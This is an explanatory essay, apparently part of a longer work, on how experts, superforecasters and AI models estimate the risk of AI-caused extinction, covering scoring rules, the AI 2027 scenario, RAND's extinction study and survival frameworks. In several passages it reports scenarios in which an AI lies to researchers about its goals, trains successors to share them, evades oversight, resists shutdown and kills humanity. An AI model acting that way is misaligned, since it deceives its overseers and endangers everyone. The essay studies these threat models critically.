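After four months of discussion, neither side had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, and felt freer to do so about distant years because nobody could embarrass them with the result. In support, they report that the people most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was. The first finding is weak evidence, though, because someone who honestly expects the danger to arrive in 2060 would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

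Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls.

The institute therefore tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly, and this time included much more conversation. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the study. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked the institute's research director why the two sides disagreed, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger had considered four explanations: that people didn't engage with each other's arguments, that they expected different things in the next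 few years, that they expected different things in the long run, or that they had different general views of the world, such as how well governments respond to danger.

Karger rejects the first two. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and by the end understood each other's arguments, but they barely converged. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups together. The best of these could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

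One of the questions was whether an independent testing organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold rise, so they can't fairly be called closed to evidence. But they thought there was only a 1% chance of one, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

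The groups agreed on much despite their different headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. These figures are not comparable with the ones for extinction, because "very bad" included the loss of half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Still, most of these sceptics evidently believe in the danger but expect it later. They disagree with the worried group largely about speed, and forecasts about speed can be checked.

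### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had progressed faster than either group expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

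The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on green technology, so their success on AI is not enough reason to believe them about extinction. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but that faster progress came only in AI.

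Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. Participants who were more accurate in the short run were neither more nor less worried about the long run, so we can't yet use the results to decide whose forecasts of extinction to trust.

They are relevant to one part of the superforecasters' reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% said they would raise it to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as profoundly. Experts in the same survey would have raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. Faster progress should therefore have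 raised both groups' estimates. But even if both became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be six times as high, because the groups also disagree about what would happen after it arrives.

### No reference class and no theory

The worry about such numbers became more urgent as more people quoted them. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the wider media were discussing p(doom), a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Current and former Anthropic employees had said publicly that they took the danger seriously. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the probability at more than 10% within a decade.

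Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on such opinions, though not to people having them. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason unless the forecaster can justify it. They see only three ways to justify such an estimate.

The first way to justify a probability is to use a reference class. For a car insurer, the choice of which drivers to count might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept, as Knight did, that whether an event has precedents is a matter of degree. Even the collapse of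 the Soviet Union had some. But the rival base rates that Alexander compared ran from about 0% to about 100%, so the choice of reference class matters far more here than it does for the insurer.

The second way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size increases, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth, although no one has seen it happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

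The tournament's participants mostly speculated. They suggested that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor find these hunches no more credible than anyone else's. That seems too harsh on some of the arguments. The one about remote villages is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a catastrophe, but nobody can derive a probability of 3% or 0.38% from it.

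### Can anyone measure skill at forecasting rare events?

That leaves the forecaster's track record. We trust weather forecasters without following their calculations because it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can justify that trust in forecasts of very unlikely events, and they support this with a calculation about the two most common ways to score a forecast.

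Suppose someone gives an event the probability *p*. Let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

logarithmic score = ln(*p*) if the event happens, ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who says 10% gets 0.1² = 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if the event occurs. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same forecast gets −0.11 if nothing happens and −2.30 if the event occurs. Under both rules, people who believe the chance is 10% do best on average by saying 10%. The rules differ most in how they treat false certainty. Someone who says 0% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, and later forecasts can still improve their average. Under the logarithmic rule they get minus infinity, and no number of later successes can improve their average.

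Suppose one forecaster knows and states the true probability of every event, while a second also knows it but gives 1% whenever the true figure is lower. How many forecasts would we need before the first had a 95% chance of being ahead? Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, the second forecaster loses an average of roughly 0.01 points under the logarithmic score and 0.01² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the losses are a hundred times smaller, about 0.0001 and 0.000001.

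Luck has a much larger effect. Scores on individual questions have a variance of about 0.1, so luck typically shifts an average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*). For this shift to be well below the difference in skill, *N* has to be around 1/0.01⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score. No one will ever make a trillion forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect whether a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks.

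The huge numbers come from two of their assumptions, however. One is that the two forecasters answer different questions. This lets luck on ordinary questions, such as who wins an election, drown out the small difference on rare ones. In a tournament everybody answers the same questions. Our two forecasters would then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, and the luck on those would cancel out. Under the logarithmic score, the perfect forecaster's average lead is 0.000025 points per question, and the variance of the lead is also about 0.000025. A 95% chance of being ahead requires the average lead to be 1.645 times its standard error, so

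*N* = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 108,000

The Brier score gives about 81,000 questions. That is still a lot, but it is a thousand times fewer than a hundred million and more than ten million times fewer than a trillion.

The other assumption is the even spread from 0 to 1, which means that 99% of the questions are useless for the purpose. Somebody who wanted to test skill at rare events would ask about rare events. Take 1,000 independent questions, each with a true chance of 0.1%. The perfect forecaster expects one of the events to happen and the cautious one expects ten. If ten were the right expectation, the chance of seeing one event or none would be

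0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%. In reality one or none would happen about 74% of the time, and anyone looking at the results would then see that the cautious forecaster's numbers were too high. The ordinary scores would notice as well. Under the logarithmic score the cautious forecaster comes out ahead only if at least four of the events happen, which has a chance of about 2%.

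Skill at forecasting rare events can therefore be measured, but it takes many independent questions. Telling 0.01% from 0.1% would take about ten times as many questions as before. A thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail this year would not be independent, because banks fail together in a crisis. After three years, the tournament had 38 answered questions of all kinds.

Narayanan and Kapoor make another argument, which would still apply if the test were better. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections doesn't imply skill at predicting alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster who passed the test with a thousand rare events would have shown that their 0.1% estimates are accurate for events like bank failures or airport closures, but this would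 not show whether they are accurate for extinction. The tournament doesn't settle the question either, since it found no connection between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

They also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because its penalty for saying 0% is infinite while the penalty for saying too much is small. An unsure forecaster will therefore play safe and report the upper end of their range. Suppose you think the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. You get the best expected score by saying about 0.5%, which is much closer to the upper figure. But 0.5% is also the correct average of what you believe and the number you should use when deciding how much to spend on protection, so the score is rewarding an honest estimate.

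### Stating a number anyway

Forecasters who defend such estimates reply that everyone makes predictions about AI, including people who avoid numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", which is as vague as Cowen's "distant possibility". They also cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They take this as proof that numbers don't communicate much. But without the number, listeners would have heard only that Khan was an optimist and wouldn't have noticed how differently she used the word.

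Numbers also allow people to check whether their opinions are consistent. In one example from the debate, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped somebody to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. The example is meant to show how two people can compare the reasons behind their estimates, but the sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, makes the overall chance at least ten in a million. The sceptic would not have discovered this by calling each outcome "very unlikely", and could resolve it by raising the first estimate or lowering the one that would follow an attack.

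The same people see changes in the estimates as an advantage. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% at the end of January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles both for and against the prospect of an invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The changing forecast was useful to anyone who had to decide whether to leave Kyiv. But unlike forecasts of extinction, it could be checked within months and came from a website with a long record on similar questions.

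These replies show that stating a probability can be worthwhile, but they don't justify any particular one, and they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing a law on a figure like 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice has a similar weakness. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader of the essay asked how they could know that if all estimates of the risk are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, partly because they fear that any small probability of a vast loss could otherwise justify anything, as in Pascal's wager. That is a defensible rule for governments, but like Cowen's appeal to the burden of proof, it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

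Another reader raised the problem, which the tournament's questions didn't address, that people both create the danger from AI and work to reduce it, often in the same company and on the same product. Someone who gives a low estimate may therefore already be assuming that people will deal with the danger, as Aschenbrenner does. The chance that an asteroid hits us doesn't depend on what we do, unless we try to deflect it, so in that case we can estimate the danger first and then decide how much to spend.

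The tournament's two groups could disagree about the probability and still agree on what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything. A person can think a danger improbable and still think too few people are working on it.

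### Newer panels, and forecasts by AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes instead of extinction, under two scenarios: one in which AI progresses slowly until 2030, and one in which AI comes to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts' main reason for the difference was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. Separate estimates are more useful to a government than a single number, because a government can influence the speed of progress, but they are still subjective.

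Three months later the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which the forecasters are themselves AI models. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, and that the whole exercise runs every week. At the launch there were four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AIRO publishes the median of their forecasts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results, which stand here beside the human ones:

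| Chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts of 2026 were less worried about 2100 than those of 2022, even though AI had progressed faster in between than either group in the tournament expected. The two panels consist of different people, so this does not show that experts have become less worried. A panel with fewer effective altruists might have given lower estimates in 2022 too.

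The institute takes the models seriously because one of them matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. That track record covers ordinary questions, so the same gap remains between those questions and extinction. The models can also access the human forecasts online, so their agreement with the experts of 2022 is not independent confirmation. Their estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) has a similar number in its title, but existential risk is a different question.

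How catastrophe is defined affects the estimates at least as much as who is answering. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The 0.3% in the table is far lower, but it refers to more than 800 million deaths, whereas MIT's panel counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe. When the institute asked its own panel about an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts gave it 62% and the superforecasters, usually the less worried group, gave it 70%.

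The forecasts of losses of that size are the most promising part of AIRO, because people will be able to see whether the losses happen. Besides catastrophes, the models forecast the total harm from AI-related epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned systems at several levels of severity, one of which is 100,000 deaths or an equivalent loss, such as $220 billion in damage. If the models give each of a hundred different losses a 5% probability and about five of them occur, there will be some reason to trust the models. The weekly updates will speed this up less than one might hope, because fifty forecasts of the same cyberattack can be checked against only one outcome.

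With enough observed losses from AI, forecasters might try to extrapolate from the small ones to the largest, as astronomers do with asteroids. This works for asteroids because large and small ones obey the same physical laws. A frequency curve for AI losses would mostly describe cyberattacks, accidents and fraud by systems that people can still switch off. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that can prevent people from switching it off, and they think it would have good reason to cause no trouble until it could. If they are right, the smaller losses would come from a different process than extinction would, and even a perfect record of forecasting them would be little help in estimating the probability of extinction.

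## AI 2027 and other extinction scenarios: does a story make a vague threat concrete?

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction without explaining how it would happen, but many critics want the explanation first. The economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* that nearly every conversation he has heard about AI safety amounts to people fretting that a superintelligence would be so smart that it might kill us all. He likens this to ants, five million years ago, asking what humans would do to their anthills in 2025. He knows of no law of the universe that rules the disaster out, but he doesn't feel he has much to add. Others have tried to explain how it could happen by writing a story.

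### A story with two endings

The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. The group thought that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they gave specific dates and quantities, knowing that this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people.

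In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 they make progress on its methods 50% faster. By January 2027 a system called Agent-2 can triple the pace, and later Agent-4 becomes a better researcher than any human. The turning point comes when OpenBrain's researchers catch the AI deceiving them. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), it has lied about the results of research into its own workings and trained its successors to share its goals instead of people's. The evidence is inconclusive and China is only months behind, so the people in charge must choose between slowing down and racing on.

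If they race, the AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. If they slow down, humanity survives, but Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced the group's later work on a podcast, describe even that ending as an irreversible concentration of power. The group wrote the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome as well, so having two endings doesn't mean it gave each a 50% chance.

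### How the dates have moved

People can check much of this story within a few years, which they can't do with a forecast for 2100. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their figures for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later revised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the story places in 2027, would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

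By then the group had pushed its forecasts back. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that it expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and that it no longer gave a date for extinction.

Since then the forecast dates have moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI has sped up progress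 by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. They all now think it likely that, unless people deliberately slow AI development, some company will in 2027 have AI researchers it would choose over the best human team working without AI.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. They deserve credit for publishing this, and people can measure the pace of research. But none of the revisions concerns the ending, and AI could kill everybody or no one whether it passes the milestones on time or ten years late.

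The title has also misled some readers about the date. In a note from November 2025, the group explains that 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and keeps falling after that. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance doesn't pass 50% until 2030. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* gives a reason to expect this pattern. A hardware breakthrough might bring the date forward a little, while strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation could push it back a long way.

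### Why detail makes a story less likely

Suppose a story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%, even though every step is likely.

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, but readers tend to feel that it makes the story more probable. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, is reminded of an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail fitted Linda, and people mistook the fit for probability. A vivid account of a machine lying to its makers can seem probable for the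 same reason.

MIRI finds *AI 2027* unrealistically smooth, because real events will include wild turns, such as a war or a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. Adding one of these would make the story more like real life but less likely to come true, since that particular event probably won't happen.

The 11% is the chance of one story, not of extinction, which other stories could also end in. It also assumes that each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. If somebody judged each step on its own, the ten figures wouldn't fix the answer:

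| How ten steps, each 80% likely on its own, are connected | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 11% |
| They all depend on whether AI progress is fast | 62% |
| They happen together or not at all | 80% |
| Whenever most of them happen, another fails | 0% |

The 62% comes from a simple example in which progress has an 80% chance of being fast. Each of the ten steps has a 97.5% chance of happening if progress is fast, but only a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step is still 80% likely on its own, but the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.975¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.1¹⁰, or about 62%.

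In *AI 2027*, many of the later inventions become more likely together once AI does most of the research. But Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the same inventions would help people defend themselves. If medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and progress kept accelerating, he finds it implausible that by mid-2030 people would still have no wearable device to protect them from new infections. The success of the earlier steps would then make the last step less likely. He admits that this argument doesn't cover every weapon in the story. It also depends on who controls the devices, because a hostile AI system that had designed them could have left a weakness in them.

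### Two or three vague paragraphs

Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios explain at length how a misaligned superintelligence could come about, but cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because its factories and solar panels have spread so far that people are in the way. Kaveh thinks the killing needs the most explaining, because it would take so much hauling, building and hiding. Kaveh suspects the writers skip the explanation because they assume a misaligned superintelligence would have thousands of reasons to kill everyone and thousands of easy ways to do it.

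This criticism is fair. If those few paragraphs leave out five more steps, each with an 80% chance, the chance of the whole story happening falls from 11% to about 3.5% (0.8¹⁵).

The objection about detection is weaker than the one about supply chains. In the race ending, the machine builds its factories openly because people put it to work and want what it produces, so for most of the time it has to hide only its purpose. But it would still have to build a worldwide machine economy in less than three years, and Kaveh has good reason to doubt that anyone could haul and assemble the material so quickly.

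### An attempt to show that it can't be done

A team at RAND has done some of the work that Kaveh finds missing. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's scientist, engineer and mathematician were all sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

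| Threat | Could AI use it to kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too scattered, and some farmland would stay usable |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausibly | The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, if it could evade international monitoring | No habitable region would remain |

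A catastrophe could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team also listed four things that an AI system would need. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing for long enough. It would also have to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create a system that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

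So the sceptics could not rule extinction out. Their hypothesis was easy to defend, though, because hardly any story about the future is conclusive. They also looked only at known threats, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that people don't know is possible. And the requirement that AI adopt extinction as an objective holds for the attacks the team studied, but perhaps not in general, since the builders in Torres's comparison kill the ants without having that as their objective.

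### Who, if anyone, means to kill

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) allow for that possibility in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Tsimerman is the mathematician whose AI safety institute Gowers advises. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the ways it could happen by whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, they classify it by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. An attack on some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional, much as the law treats a murderer who also kills bystanders.

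They write a short story for each of the five classes. In the story for the unintentional class, robots win legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, customers and voters. Most people starve because covering land with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it. In the other four, automated armies escalate a conflict between states, robotics companies go to war with their own governments, a small group uses AI to end humanity, and AI systems seize power and later get rid of the people they no longer need.

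Only one of the five classes requires an AI system that means to kill, so proving that no AI system would ever want to harm people would still leave the other four. The difficulty of predicting a superintelligence's decisions is also less central than it seemed, because in several of the stories people make the decisive choices.

Critch and Tsimerman want to answer the question "But how?" publicly, so that people no longer feel odd for raising the subject. They give no probabilities. The five classes are exhaustive, as they say, but only because either someone meant to kill or nobody did. The same scheme would also cover far-fetched causes of extinction, so its being exhaustive doesn't show that any scenario is likely.

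### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity would escape. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. One of the premises has to fail if people are to survive, and they describe four main ways this could happen:

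- **Technical plateau:** science never finds a way to build such systems.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see a difficulty in each. Money and talent are pouring into AI, and a ban would have to hold everywhere even though each country would gain by breaking it. Even a system with no interest in people would compete with them for resources. If it left for space, its makers would go back to building one that stayed and was useful. They are asking about survival over a few thousand years, so oversight would have to work for that long. If the risk were only 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

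Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of doom is the product of four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier ways have already failed. The table gives some of Cappelen and colleagues' examples:

| Outlook | Chances that the four ways fail | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
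| Trusts alignment most | 90%, 80%, 50%, 60% | 21.6% |
| Trusts a ban most | 95%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chances of failure are nine times the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times as high. "Doom" here includes a drastic fall in population and a lasting loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, so these figures cannot be compared with forecasts of extinction by 2100.

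Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%, and that anyone who puts it lower has to be surprisingly confident. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would still need to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, just to get the risk down to 5% (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05).

Dependence can make the result much worse. Imagine someone who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist and thinks each equally likely to be right. Considered on its own, each way of surviving then has a 50% chance of failing, just as it does for the moderate optimist. But the chance of doom is

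0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33

or 33% instead of 6%. If the technical plateau fails, this person has learned that the pessimist is probably right, and should raise the chance that the ban fails to 82%, and later chances to about 90%. A race between companies or countries could connect the four in the same way, because it would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for alignment and oversight.

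A writer can also lower the estimated chance of doom by thinking of more ways to survive, just as adding steps to a story makes it less likely to come true. Cappelen and colleagues mention some ways that fit their scheme badly, such as several hostile AI systems holding one another in check. If we count that as a fifth way with a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's estimate falls from 6.25% to about 3%.

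Cappelen and colleagues say their approach moves the burden of proof to the people who expect humanity to survive. It usefully makes those people say which way of surviving they are counting on, but the four figures in the calculation are still opinions.

### The route that nobody listed

Whenever a critic finds a flaw in one route to extinction, someone can reply that a superintelligence might take another route that nobody has thought of. The reply is reasonable, because a list made by people will leave out routes that only a far better mind could find. But because the list is never complete, ruling out routes one at a time can't disprove the threat. This is why some critics call the threat unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it.

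A general limit could refute it, though. Physicists reject perpetual-motion machines without inspecting each new design because the conservation of energy rules them all out. RAND's requirement that AI be able to carry on without people comes close to such a limit. *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) relies on the same point, arguing that people can simply turn today's AI off because it needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock. As long as AI depends on people in this way, that counts against every route to extinction, including those nobody has listed. It wouldn't stop a system that could kill everyone at once and would do so even if it then stopped working. The dependence may also end as robots improve, but people can check whether it still holds.

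A failed search also counts for something. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists, and that a team like RAND's would find it 30% of the time if it did. If the team finds nothing, your estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

If the team would have found it 90% of the time, your estimate should fall to about 9%. People are probably bad at finding what a superintelligence would find, so the smaller change is more realistic. But the estimate should still fall, because anyone who would worry more if RAND had found an easy route has to worry at least slightly less if it finds none. The reply about unlisted routes becomes unfalsifiable only when the person making it refuses to count failed searches at all. The same reply applies to survival, since humanity might survive in a way that isn't among the four.

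Some critics reject this kind of forecasting. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how its writer feared superintelligence for about a decade before being persuaded otherwise by the physicist David Deutsch's theory of knowledge. Deutsch argues that nobody can predict future discoveries, because anyone who knew their content would already have made them. If so, nobody can foresee the inventions on which a scenario depends. But people can sometimes predict how fast a field will move without knowing what it will discover, and the *AI 2027* team has had some success at that. Deutsch's argument also gives no reason to expect unforeseeable discoveries to benefit people.

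### What to watch for, and what to do about it

In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction, and a better story wouldn't provide one. But a writer can show that a disaster is possible by describing steps that are each possible and that fit together. Spelling out the steps also shows where the plan could fail and what people would see beforehand. Scribner lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Gyges would start to worry if an AI system could get its own electricity, spare parts and guarded building. *AI 2027* suggests an earlier sign, an AI system that falsifies the research meant to reveal its goals.

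People can also act on a weak point without agreeing on a probability. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety, all of which would help even if AI never threatened anyone. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain disaster.

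What people should do can depend on how they hope to survive. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city's destruction would have led to a ban on development, then by saving the city the device allowed everyone to be killed later. Cappelen and colleagues want safety researchers to think about how to turn accidents and near misses into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

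In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what they would like to happen. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. As with the extinction story, each step this one depends on lowers its chance of coming true. If it needs ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has an 11% chance. But people who like the plan can work to make each step more likely, and raising each one to 95% would raise the overall chance to 60%.

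## The safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2: what tests of today's models say about stronger ones

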